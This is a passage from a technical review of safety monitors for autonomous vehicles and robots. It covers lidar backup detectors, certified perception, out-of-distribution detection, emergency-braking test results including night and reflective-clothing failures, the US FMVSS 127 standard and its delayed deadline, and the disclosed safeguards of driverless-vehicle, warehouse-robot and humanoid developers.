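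The second test was a simulation in which the car approached a vehicle in its path. The team combined eight starting speeds (5 to 40 m/s) with ten distances (10 to 100 m) and three set-ups, and ran each combination ten times, for 2,400 runs. In one set-up, the main software drove alone. In another, the main software had crashed and the car braked from the start, which shows the best that braking can achieve. In the third, used in about 800 runs, the team deleted the vehicle from the main software's list to imitate a missed detection.

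At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the runs with missed detections had the same outcomes as those with immediate braking. Some collisions were unavoidable in both. For example, a car at 15 m/s needs 15 m to stop, so it could not avoid a crash when it started 10 m away. Above 17.71 m/s, the runs with missed detections had more collisions than those with immediate braking, although the car still often stopped in time.

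In the simulation, the parts worked together and the calculated limit held for this case. Every obstacle was a vehicle, so the simulation provides little evidence about pedestrians. In a separate run without faults, the checking program caused some extra braking for an obstacle in the next lane but hardly slowed the car. One run is too few to estimate how often passengers would experience such braking.

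### Combining a fixed rule with learned filters

Buerkle and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms. Their monitor also uses lidar and begins with a fixed rule, which gives each point a score from 0 to 1 based on its height above the road and the slope around it. Points that score above 0.9 always count as obstacles. For scores between 0.5 and 0.9, two neural networks help to decide, one trained on lidar data and the other on camera images. The networks' mistakes can therefore affect only these doubtful points.

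The test used 3,046 objects on the road within 36 m of the car, taken from a public dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft. The main system was PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data. It reports an object only if its confidence exceeds a threshold.

| System | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, threshold 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| Neural network, threshold 0.3 | 34 | 45 |
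| Neural network, threshold 0.2 | 20 | 115 |
| Fixed rule, normal setting | 15 | 41 |
| Fixed rule, sensitive setting | 4 | 539 |
| Full monitor | 4 | 59 |
| Neural network at 0.5 with full monitor | 4 | 62 |

Adding the monitor to the network at a threshold of 0.5 cut misses from 90 to 4 but raised false alarms from 9 to 62. Lowering the network's own threshold was much less effective. Even at 0.3, the network missed a cyclist in plain view, and in another scene a change of 0.1 in the threshold made it miss a truck directly ahead. All four objects the monitor missed were largely hidden behind a nearer vehicle that it had detected.

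Causes of the false alarms included overhanging branches, roadside plants and spray behind a car on a wet road. Buerkle and colleagues give a false-alarm rate of at most 2%, which is the share of reported objects that were not real (59 of 3,101 for the monitor alone). It is not a rate per check or per hour, so it doesn't show how often a car would brake unnecessarily. The test frames also came from the same scenes as the training frames, which probably improved the results for both the main network and the learned lidar filter.

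### Certified control

In Perception Simplex, the backup has to detect obstacles by itself. Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, give that work to the main system. Before each action, the main system must produce a certificate, a set of lidar points sorted into objects, together with each object's speed. The sensor signs its readings digitally so that faulty software can't invent points. A small monitor then makes five checks:

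1. The points in each object are close enough together to belong to one thing.
2. They move at similar velocities.
3. Every cell of a grid covering the view ahead contains at least one point.
4. Every point labelled as road is at road height.
5. No object is within the car's stopping distance.

If a check fails, the monitor can order emergency braking. The third check guards against missed detections. If the main system leaves a person out of the certificate, the cells that the person fills have no points and the certificate fails. A cell large enough to contain both the person and some background could still pass, so the cells must be small. The fourth check detects when the main system mistakes a person for part of the road. The monitor ignores all labels except the distinction between road and obstacles, so calling a pedestrian a car would not affect the result.

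The researchers tried four scenarios in a driving simulator. In one, based on the Tempe crash, a bicycle crossed the road. The main system identified the bicycle as an object, and the monitor detected that it was too close for the car's speed. This tests the distance check but not the more interesting case in which the main system misses the bicycle. The paper gives no rates of misses or false alarms.

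The paper lists several practical problems. The checks don't allow for sensor noise or missing points, both of which are common in real lidar data. A surface at a steep angle to the beam can also fail the checks, because neighbouring points on it are far apart. The design also needs a velocity for every point, which most lidars don't measure. Of the designs here, it divides the work in the most appealing way, since checking a certificate is simpler than detecting objects, but the published evidence for it is limited.

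### Two detectors on a model car

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, tested a monitor on a physical one-eighth-scale model car. One neural network detected objects with a stereo camera and another with a lidar camera. The monitor computed a zone around the car from its speed and steering angle, then compared the two networks' detections in that zone by class, distance, width and height.

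The experiments covered three scenarios. In two of them, only the lidar camera detected a wooden dummy. The monitor correctly raised no alarm when the dummy stood outside the zone, and it raised an alarm when the dummy stood inside. In the third, both cameras detected a traffic light, and the monitor raised no alarm.

The car and the objects were stationary throughout, and the monitor only changed the colour of a light on a control screen. Aslam and colleagues left the car's response to later work. The experiment shows that the software runs on real sensors, but not whether a moving car would stop in time.

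Because this monitor compares classes, it could detect a wrong label that Perception Simplex would miss, if the other detector gets the label right. But both detectors used YOLO Nano, and Nagao and Machida found that versions of YOLO share many of their errors. The team also calculated distances from the lidar camera's data, so an error in that sensor could affect both lists. If both detectors miss a person, both lists are empty and the monitor treats them as consistent.

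### Correcting a distance before the car acts on it

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* describes a method that adjusts the network's output and lets the car drive on, which makes for a more pleasant ride than a monitor that brakes on every disagreement. The researchers recorded 5,000 pairs of network outputs and true positions in many kinds of simulated weather. They used these pairs to train a second network that takes an output and estimates the set of true situations that could have produced it. The car then acts on the most dangerous of these situations. For instance, if the camera software reports a car 30 m ahead but the true distance could be anything from 22 to 33 m, the controller receives 22 m.

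The experiment simulated a cruise control system that follows another car and keeps to its lane. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering methods made 54 scenarios. All 54 ended safely with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather did with the real camera software. The other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of those 45, or 73%. The corrected runs took on average 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception.

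A theorem guarantees safety if the estimated set always contains the true situation. On data that the second network had not trained on, the set contained it 91.2% of the time, and the researchers attribute the 12 failures to the remaining cases. Their results suggest that the steering method also mattered. The correction rescued all 15 failing scenarios with one method, 12 with another, and only 6 with the third. Whether the correction is adequate may therefore depend on the car.

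The only road user in these scenarios was the car in front. If the method also had to allow for unseen pedestrians in fog, the car could hardly move, as with a filter that has a very large error bound.

### Missed objects that matter to the planned path

Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute the region around a car in which detection errors matter to safety. The region contains every road user that could collide with the car if both moved in the worst possible way. A fixed circle around the car is a poor choice, because a distant vehicle approaching fast may be more dangerous than a close one driving away. They want the region to include every dangerous object, and accept that it will also include some harmless ones.

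In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that worst-case regions raise too many alarms. They trained a neural network, SPARQ, to rate the car's planned path as safe, risky or critical and, if necessary, pick a better one. Its inputs are the scene as the car perceives it, the planned path, and the position and speed of an object the car has missed. They created training examples by adding or removing road users in real driving recordings from Las Vegas.

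SPARQ achieved 90% accuracy and 90% recall averaged over the three ratings. It can rate 256 possible paths in 0.024 s, or about 42 times a second. For the critical rating alone, it compares with two worst-case methods as follows:

| Method | Critical paths caught | Critical alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 92% | 72% |
| Everywhere the missed road user could go | 99% | 30% |
| Worst-case moves by both | 94% | 23% |

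SPARQ raises far fewer needless alarms, but it overlooks 8% of the critical paths, compared with 1% for the most cautious method. The team defined "critical" with a scoring rule that assumes pedestrians keep walking at a constant velocity, so the percentages measure agreement with that rule, not actual collisions. Every test scene also contained a missed object. Such cases are much rarer on ordinary roads, so a larger share of the alarms there would be false.

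SPARQ needs another monitor to locate the missed object, and the experiments assumed that one had done so correctly. A lidar backup like the one in Perception Simplex could locate the object, and SPARQ would then choose between braking and steering around it.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Another family of monitors checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, rather than looking for obstacles. Ferreira and colleagues describe several ways the input may differ. The object may belong to no class the network was trained to recognize, such as a dog when the network has no "dog" label. Fog or a damaged sensor may degrade the image. A familiar object may look unusual, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when all the training images were taken in summer. An attacker may also have altered the scene.

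Some of these monitors use the network's confidence and raise an alarm when its most likely label has a low probability. Others use the network's internal features, the numbers it computes before assigning a label. One such method, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest boxes that contain the features of all the training images and flags any new image whose features fall outside them.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither a network's uncertainty nor the distance of its features from the training data measures unfamiliarity. A network can be unsure about a familiar sight, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a van, and features can lie far from the training data even when the input is not of a new kind. They found that larger models, more data and training on examples of unfamiliar inputs did not remove the problem.

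Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would be the wrong tool for catching mistakes. Their example is a network that sorts small photographs into classes such as cat, ship and truck. It classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly, 80.4% when they doubled the brightness, and 37.9% when they quadrupled it.

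Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 original images and 1,000 brightened by a factor of two, and flags exactly the brightened ones. It discards 196 wrong answers from the network, but also 804 correct ones. It accepts all 63 wrong answers on the original images because those images are familiar. In a car, these errors would be ordinary pedestrians in ordinary daylight whom the network misclassifies. Although the monitor detects brightened images perfectly, it misses 24% of the network's errors, and four out of five of its alarms are needless.

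Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how many wrong outputs they catch. They compared six monitors on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, using two networks, and found that the monitor best at spotting unfamiliar images was not always the one that caught the most errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard and points out that even the training data usually contain images that the network misclassifies. A monitor that learns to accept everything resembling the training data will accept those errors too. Guérin and colleagues got better monitors by removing the misclassified images before training the monitors.

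Unfamiliar objects remain a hazard. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested image classifiers on microscope images and rangoli, the patterned floor art of South Asia. The classifiers had no label for either kind of picture, and they gave each kind many unrelated labels. If a driving network did the same with an unusual vehicle or costume, any part of the car's software that relied on the label would behave unpredictably. Ferreira and colleagues advise that the response to an unknown kind of object should not depend on getting a better label later, because the network has no correct label to give. The car can still treat the object as occupied space and keep clear of it.

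## Test-track results for automatic emergency braking

Test organisations routinely test automatic emergency braking (AEB) by having a full-size car brake for a person or a dummy, which none of the experiments above did. Carmakers already fit AEB to almost every new car in the United States. In these tests, it performs well in daylight but much less consistently in the dark, when 77% of US pedestrian deaths occur.

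### From detection to braking

Pedestrian AEB uses cameras, radar or both. *Automatic Emergency Braking With Pedestrian Detection Tested* covers eight cars from model years 2019 to 2022, whose systems used one or two cameras, a camera with radar, or radar alone. Radar uses reflected radio waves to measure an object's distance and closing speed. It works in the dark, but a human body reflects the waves only weakly. A camera image shows shapes that software can classify if there is enough light.

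From the distance and closing speed, the system computes the time to collision:

TTC = distance / closing speed

A car travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) takes about 2 seconds to reach a person standing 22 m ahead. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the US road safety regulator, describes how the braking system responds as the car gets closer. The system first warns the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration. It then applies the brakes if the driver does nothing, or adds braking force if the driver brakes too gently.

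To stop before the collision, the car has to begin reacting when the time to collision is still at least

t + v/(2a)

which is the stopping distance divided by the speed. With the earlier reaction time of 0.3 s and deceleration of 7 m/s², this is 1.1 s at 40 km/h and 1.5 s at 60 km/h.

At that moment, a person crossing the road may not be in the car's path yet. Someone walking at 5 km/h who will be hit by the middle of the bumper in 1.5 s is still 2.1 m from the car's centre line, and more than a metre outside the path of a car 1.8 m wide. A system that braked for every object moving towards the road would often brake for people who were about to stop at the kerb.

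Partly to limit such false alarms, many systems brake only for objects that their software recognises as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle. This kind of AEB therefore depends on correct labels, and the car may not brake if the classifier mislabels or misses a person.

### Results by day and night

In a typical test, a motorised platform pulls a dummy across a closed track as a car approaches at a set speed. The driver doesn't brake, and instruments record whether the car hits the dummy and, if so, at what speed.

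AAA, the American Automobile Association, tested automatic emergency braking in 2025 with an adult dummy and cars travelling at 25 mph (40 km/h), an ordinary city speed. According to Carrier Management (2025), a news site for insurers, the cars avoided the dummy 60% of the time at night, up from 0% in 2019, but still hit it in four runs out of ten. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) reports that the tests followed the 2019 procedure so that the night results could be compared.

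The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, rates automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. IIHS's *New ratings address pedestrian crashes* (2019) reported the first results. All came from daylight tests, and 9 of 11 small SUVs earned one of the top two ratings. IIHS added a night test in 2022. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reported that 19 of the first 23 vehicles earned one of the top two ratings in daylight. At night, only four earned the top rating, and more than half got the lowest rating or no credit, according to FenderBender's article of the same title (2022).

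Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybertruck, Volkswagen ID Buzz, Ford F-150 Lightning, And More New EVs* describes ten scenarios in the current IIHS test, eight of them at night, with low beams and with high beams. In the two daylight scenarios, a child dummy comes out from behind a parked car as the test car approaches at 12 or 25 mph (19 or 40 km/h). Every electric model in the round of tests the article covers earned one of the top two ratings, "good" or "acceptable".

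Carmakers have a strong incentive to do well because IIHS gives its safety awards only to models with one of those two ratings (IIHS, *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards*, 2026). Jalopnik's *More Cars Get IIHS Top Safety Pick Awards Despite Tougher 2026 Rules* counted 63 winners. A rating can't be converted into an impact rate, because IIHS gives credit for slowing down as well as for stopping.

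Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, has tested pedestrian AEB since 2016 and added night tests in 2018. It awards points on a scale, so its star ratings can't be compared directly with AAA's percentages.

### Reflective clothing

Road workers wear reflective clothing so that drivers notice them at night. In the IIHS paper *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2024), Kidd and Spivey tested whether this clothing also helps AEB. They drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark.

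The dummy wore one of four outfits: all black, black with a reflective jacket, black with reflective strips, or white. The strips followed a "biological motion" pattern, which marks the moving parts of the body so that drivers recognise someone walking. Light towers set the lighting at the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux. The cars used low beams with every combination of outfit and lighting, and high beams only with the all-black outfit at 0 lux.

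The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs, the CX-5 in 88% and the Forester in 2%. The table shows how much each car slowed before reaching the dummy, with the remaining speed in brackets.

| Outfit and lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, high beams, unlit road | 40% (24 km/h) | 68% (13 km/h) | 100% |
| Black, low beams, unlit road | 0% (40 km/h) | 30% (28 km/h) | 100% |
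| Reflective strips, low beams, all road lighting | 0% (40 km/h) | 0% (40 km/h) | 100% in all but one run |

The CX-5 result is the most troubling, because adding the strips eliminated what braking the car had done. The CR-V failed to slow for the black outfit on an unlit road with low beams, so the strips could not make that case worse. With the towers on, it slowed somewhat for the black outfit but not at all for the strips. In the Forester's one failure, the dummy wore the strips under 10 lux of lighting, and the car still lost more than 80% of its speed, according to CarExpert's *Reflective clothing could make you invisible to AEB systems*. It would have hit the dummy at less than 8 km/h.

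Kidd and Spivey suggest that the sensors may be inadequate or that the detection software may be "too brittle" to cope with how people look at night. The software may fail because headlights turn the strips into bright bands on an almost invisible body, which may look little like the people in the training images. The Forester, a production car of the same year, handled nearly all these cases. Its system measures distance by comparing the views from two cameras, which may have helped, but results from a single model can't separate the effect of the cameras from that of the software.

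The study covered three cars, one speed and one adult dummy, so it can't show how common the problem is. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) suggests that newer cars still have it. AAA dressed its dummy in the fluorescent and reflective shirt and trousers that roadside assistance crews wear, which meet the highest US visibility class (ANSI Class 3). By day the cars avoided this dummy 95% of the time. At night the clothing's effect ranged, depending on the car, from better avoidance to what AAA called "complete loss of detection".

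David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called the failures a "worrisome blind spot". The failures are also direct evidence that these systems depend on a person's appearance. A label-free detector should respond the same way to a person in a given position whatever they are wearing, although very bright reflections can disturb some sensors.

### The US standard

US regulators have adopted a minimum standard for pedestrian AEB, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which does not bind carmakers yet. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the government's online text, sets out six pedestrian tests:

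| Dummy | Dummy's speed | Car's speed | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right, a quarter of the way across the car's front | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right, halfway across | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing quickly from the left, halfway across | 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child crossing from behind two parked cars | 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Day |
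| Adult standing with their back to the car | 0 | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking away from the car along its lane | 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

Testers run the dark tests once with low beams and once with high beams. In every test the car must warn the driver, brake by itself and not touch the dummy. This is much stricter than a rating scale, because a car that avoids the dummy 95% of the time does not comply. Testers may also choose any speed in the range, so a carmaker can't prepare for only one or two known speeds.

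In the child test, the parked cars can stand as close as 2.2 m to the centre of the test car's path, so a camera in the middle of the car first sees the child dummy about 2.3 m from that line. The dummy then takes 1.7 s to reach the line, and a car at 50 km/h covers 23 m in that time. With the reaction time and braking assumed above, the car needs 18 m to stop. That leaves the system 5 m, or less than 0.4 s, to pick out the dummy and decide to brake.

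Two further tests check for false alarms, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. Such a plate can produce a strong radar echo. In the other, the car passes between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. In both tests, AEB must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the driver's braking.

The standard also addresses one kind of shared failure by requiring the system to check itself continuously for faults, including dirt on a sensor, and to light a warning when it can no longer meet the requirements. The warning helps an attentive driver but does not slow the car.

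### A deadline in doubt

NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024 and gave large carmakers until September 1, 2029 to comply. It estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year, including people whose cars would otherwise hit the vehicle in front. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025. It called the rule "practically impossible with available technology" (Carrier Management, 2025) and objected especially to the requirement that cars avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). The court paused the case in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the rule (National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

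On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking to September 1, 2031 for large carmakers and to 2032 for small ones. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, invites public comments for 60 days after the proposal is officially published, so 2029 was still the legal date in early December 2026. The agency says that 2025 models in its preliminary tests had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

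In 2024 the same agency had judged the technology ready, because many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided the dummy, even at speeds above those in its test procedures at the time. The two findings are compatible, because avoiding a dummy in many runs is easier than avoiding it in every run. A car at 60 km/h also needs twice the stopping distance of a car at 40 km/h, and even at 40 km/h AAA's cars hit the dummy in four out of ten night runs. In the notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency worries that carmakers may be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not sell them. That concern is reasonable, but a later deadline also weakens the pressure to improve night performance.

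### Streets are harder than tracks

FMVSS 127 specifies that tests take place on a dry, even surface, with clean sensors and no rain or fog. Apart from the test props, nothing may stand within 7.4 m of either side of the car's path. On a real street, parked vans and trees hide people, and there are more objects, such as signs and bins, that the software could confuse with people.

The standard also does not cover dusk or lit streets, because its day tests require at least 2,000 lux and its dark tests allow at most 0.2 lux. Kidd and Spivey tested lit crossings between those limits, at 10 and 20 lux, and their results there varied with the car and the clothing.

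The dummies represent few of the people a car may meet. One is an adult and the other a child, each with a prescribed size, appearance and radar reflection. Neither crouches, uses a wheelchair or, like the woman killed in Tempe, pushes a bicycle. Both FMVSS 127 and the IIHS test use the child dummy only in daylight, although Li and colleagues found that detectors missed children even more often at night.

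A system can also do well on a known test without doing well in general. The CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-highest rating, in the IIHS night test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers (Carrier Management (2025)), but it hit the dummy in 84% of Kidd and Spivey's runs. This shows that a rating may be a poor guide to performance after a small change in clothing. It doesn't prove that Honda tuned the system to the test, because the lighting also differed and IIHS gave credit for slowing down. The redesigned 2026 CX-5 now rates "good" in the pedestrian test, according to The Brake Report, but that rating doesn't show whether it would brake for a dummy wearing reflective strips. Test organisations could reduce this problem by changing the dummy's clothes without notice.

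The number of runs also limits the conclusions. Showing that a car fails in fewer than one in a hundred runs would take about 300 runs without a collision for each combination of speed, lighting and clothing, by the same calculation as for the factory detector.

Needless braking is even harder to measure on a track, because it may happen only once in thousands of hours. Land Line, a magazine for truckers, reports that NHTSA has been investigating needless braking in certain Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. FMVSS 127 doesn't apply to heavy trucks. Even if it did, its tests would probably miss some of the causes that truckers describe, such as the shadow of an overpass, because the standard doesn't allow overhead structures above the test track.

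## What developers disclose about their safeguards

Most of what outsiders know about the safeguards in driverless taxis and warehouse robots comes from the companies that build them. Test organisations can't buy a driverless taxi and drive it at a dummy, as they can with an ordinary car, and most warehouse robots work in buildings closed to the public. The companies describe their designs in outline but publish little about how well each safeguard works by itself.

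### Five designs for driverless vehicles

The table shows one safeguard from each of five developers. The answers about labels are partly inferred, because the companies rarely address that question directly.

| Developer | Safeguard | Does it need a label? | What it does about a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A program that checks planned paths | Probably for some checks | Not specified |
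| Zoox | A collision checker with its own perception software | Probably not for an obstacle in the car's path | Intervenes (manoeuvre not specified) |
| Mobileye | Separate camera and radar-lidar channels | Probably, to predict movement | Switches to a fallback plan |
| Nvidia | Rule-based checks, including AEB | Often, in the case of AEB | Brakes |
| Aurora | A monitor for faults in the truck's equipment and software | No, but it may not notice a wrong label | Drives to a safe place and stops |

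Waymo's driving software has a layer that checks the paths a learned model generates. According to Waymo, the model combines camera, lidar and radar data into a set of objects and attributes, which the car can use for safety checks while driving. The model also generates signals for checking its own paths. A check that relied only on this information from the model would miss any person the model missed. Waymo calls the checking layer "separate and rigorous" but doesn't say whether it has its own sensors, what the car does after rejecting a path, or how often the layer makes mistakes.

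Fox News reports that Waymo's cars also have a backup computer and secondary braking and steering systems. This hardware protects against a broken part, but if the main computer misclassified a person, a backup running the same classifier would make the same mistake.

Waymo tests how well the whole car avoids collisions. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes scenarios in which another road user creates a conflict that calls for an urgent evasive manoeuvre. One of Waymo's benchmarks is a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the hazard. Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, the Reference Driver, which treats driving as an effort to minimise surprise. Such tests can show that a car avoids crashes at least as well as a careful human, but not which layer of the system is responsible. To test the checking layer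 alone, engineers would have to feed it dangerous paths and count how many it rejects.

Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, describes a more independent check. Zoox (2026) says in its safety framework that an extra layer uses "its own perception and algorithms" to decide whether a planned path is safe, and can intervene if it isn't. According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Software Engineer* (2026), this system processes raw sensor data with both geometric algorithms and deep learning, and looks for obstacles along the car's intended path. An older Zoox advertisement lists its inputs as lidar, radar, cameras and long-wave infrared, which registers heat.

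The geometric part resembles the lidar algorithm in Perception Simplex and should work for any kind of obstacle. However, the system appears to share its sensors with the main software, so dirt or smoke could affect both. Job advertisements are also weak evidence, since they describe work that Zoox is hiring for and not necessarily what its cars carry. *Perception Collision Avoidance* (King, Kling and colleagues, 2020) and *Collision avoidance system with trajectory validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2021), two Zoox patent documents, describe a secondary system that can take control from the primary one, but they also may not reflect what the cars carry.

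Zoox's recall reports are more informative about failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a missed detection in which a car that was stopped or barely moving could lose track of a person lying right beside it and start moving again. Zoox stated that this risk does not occur at higher speeds. One reason it gave was that a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but that safeguard acts only after the car has hit someone.

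In June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) states that the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, and that Zoox updated all 105 cars. The report leaves the space for the cause blank and doesn't mention the collision checker, so an outsider can't tell whether the checker stopped the car, failed to stop it sooner, or had no obstacle to detect.

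An earlier recall concerned false alarms. In April 2024, a Zoox test car in San Francisco wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle passing between lanes. The car braked too hard and the motorcycle hit it from behind, according to NHTSA. A checker that can override the main system also has to avoid false alarms, and Zoox hasn't published its rate of needless interventions.

### Separate channels and rule-based checks

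Mobileye uses two channels, one with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar, and each builds a complete model of the car's surroundings. Mobileye says that it filters each model through Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and has run a separate fleet of development cars for each channel. The fleets are stronger evidence than a diagram that the channels are separate, because a car that drives on radar and lidar alone can't be relying on cameras.

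The fleets do not show that the channels miss different people. Mobileye argues that separating the sensors makes the channels more independent, meaning that the chance of both missing a critical object is the product of their individual chances of missing it. The camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues tested missed the same pedestrians more often than that product predicts. Mobileye's detectors may do so less often, and if so, the company could show it by publishing how often both channels miss the same person on the same roads.

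Mobileye also has to decide what happens when the channels disagree. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* describes a 2025 talk that contrasted two options. In one, the car brakes whenever any sensor signals that it should, which leads to more false alarms. In the other, called Primary-Guardian-Fallback, the primary system makes a plan and the guardian checks it. If the guardian rejects the primary's plan, the car switches to the fallback's.

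The car then makes a dangerous move only if at least two of the three parts fail. As with a car that brakes when two of three detectors agree, even a small share of failures with a common cause would account for most of the remaining risk.

Nvidia, which supplies computers and software to carmakers, sells its safeguards under the name Halos. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a learned driving model, Alpamayo, alongside "independent safety checks" and redundant hardware. Self Driving Cars 360 describes the checks as rule-based functions that stay within defined bounds, including automatic emergency braking and collision warning. Rules are easier to analyse than a neural network, but they still depend on information about where people are. Nvidia says it has mathematically proved the guarantees of an older filter, the Safety Force Field, but that filter depends on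 the vehicle's own perception of its surroundings.

Halos also uses development processes certified by TÜV SÜD, a German testing company. Such certification covers how engineers work, such as how they trace and test requirements. It does not measure what share of pedestrians the finished system detects.

Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, uses a monitor designed mainly to catch faults. It checks the driving software, sensors and onboard computer, and steers the truck to a safe stopping place when it detects a problem. Engineers demonstrated this on public roads by introducing artificial faults that the truck registered as sensor damage, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The demonstration shows that the fallback manoeuvre can work in traffic, but not that the monitor would detect a misclassification, since a classifier can mislabel a person while every component is working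 properly.

FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut* reports that Aurora planned to start on highways with speed limits of up to 75 mph (121 km/h). A truck at that speed that reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 150 m to stop. Its main perception system therefore has to detect a person on the road from that distance, however good the fault monitor is.

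### Robots among warehouse workers

Many driverless warehouse vehicles carry a safety laser scanner that triggers a stop when it detects an object inside a protective field. The field moves with the vehicle, and the controller switches to a longer one as the vehicle speeds up. As on a factory robot, the scanner does not need to classify the object, but it usually covers only a flat plane near the floor and can miss a load or an arm that sticks out above that plane.

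Amazon, the largest user of such robots, has disclosed less about how its own robots stop. Amazon says its older Hercules and Titan robots stay in confined areas, while the newer Proteus moves freely through a site and uses sensors to avoid objects. Fortune (2022) describes a company video in which Proteus shines a green beam ahead of itself and waits when a person steps into the beam. Amazon credits its "advanced safety, perception, and navigation technology", which could describe either a certified scanner or a learned detector. The difference matters because a learned detector might miss a worker in an unusual posture.

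For the confined areas, Amazon has a vest that signals the robots so they can detect a worker without vision. According to Amazon, a worker picking up a fallen item activates an access path on the vest and walks onto the robots' floor, and any robot that gets too close stops. Robotics 24/7's *Can Robots Help Build A Better Supply Chain Future?* adds that robots slow down or change their route to avoid the area.

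Workers previously marked by hand the grid cells where they would be working, so that the traffic software could route robots around those cells. Retail Gazette quotes an Amazon executive as saying that the vest lets robots detect a person from further away and removes the need for this marking. The vest works alongside the robots' existing obstacle avoidance, which still has to protect anyone who enters without a working vest. Its signal means that robots don't have to recognise a person by sight, but it also adds new ways to fail, such as a flat battery or a worker forgetting to activate the vest.

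Amazon's published injury figures can't show how well the vest works. According to company figures reported by GeekWire, the rate of recordable injuries in 2022 was 15% lower at sites with robots than at sites without them. Those figures cover all kinds of injuries, including those from lifting, and the sites may differ in other ways. BTW Media also cautions that the company's safety comparisons are observational.

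### Stopping a humanoid

Cutting the power is a safe response to an emergency for most industrial robots because brakes lock the arm in place. But a humanoid needs power to balance, so if a safeguard cuts the power, the robot may fall on the person the safeguard was meant to protect.

A simple model gives a sense of the danger. Treat the robot as a uniform rod of length L that tips over around its feet. As it falls, its potential energy turns into rotation, so the top reaches the ground at a speed of

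v = √(3gL)

where g is 9.8 m/s². For a robot 1.7 m tall, this is 7.1 m/s (25 km/h). A fall that begins with a 5° lean takes about 1.2 s, during which a person walking towards the robot covers 1.9 m. Since the robot can land 1.7 m from its feet, the separation distance would be about 3.6 m, even with no allowance for detection time. A real robot with limp joints would probably crumple and land closer, but the model shows why a protective field designed for a robot arm is a poor fit.

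Designers can have the robot freeze its arms while its legs continue to balance, step away from the person, or crouch before the power goes off. Each option requires the balancing software to keep working during the emergency, so that software becomes part of the safeguard. If a fault in the software caused the stop, a controlled crouch may no longer be possible.

Existing standards offer little help. Most assume a robot that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still, the engineering association IEEE (2025) found. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not apply to industrial sites.

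A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill this gap for industrial robots that balance actively, whether they have legs or wheels. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, still under committee review. Novanta, a robot component supplier involved in the project, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. Robot Today reports that only China has a complete national standard specific to humanoids, and that the robot's intelligence is certified under it, whereas the workspace is certified in North America.

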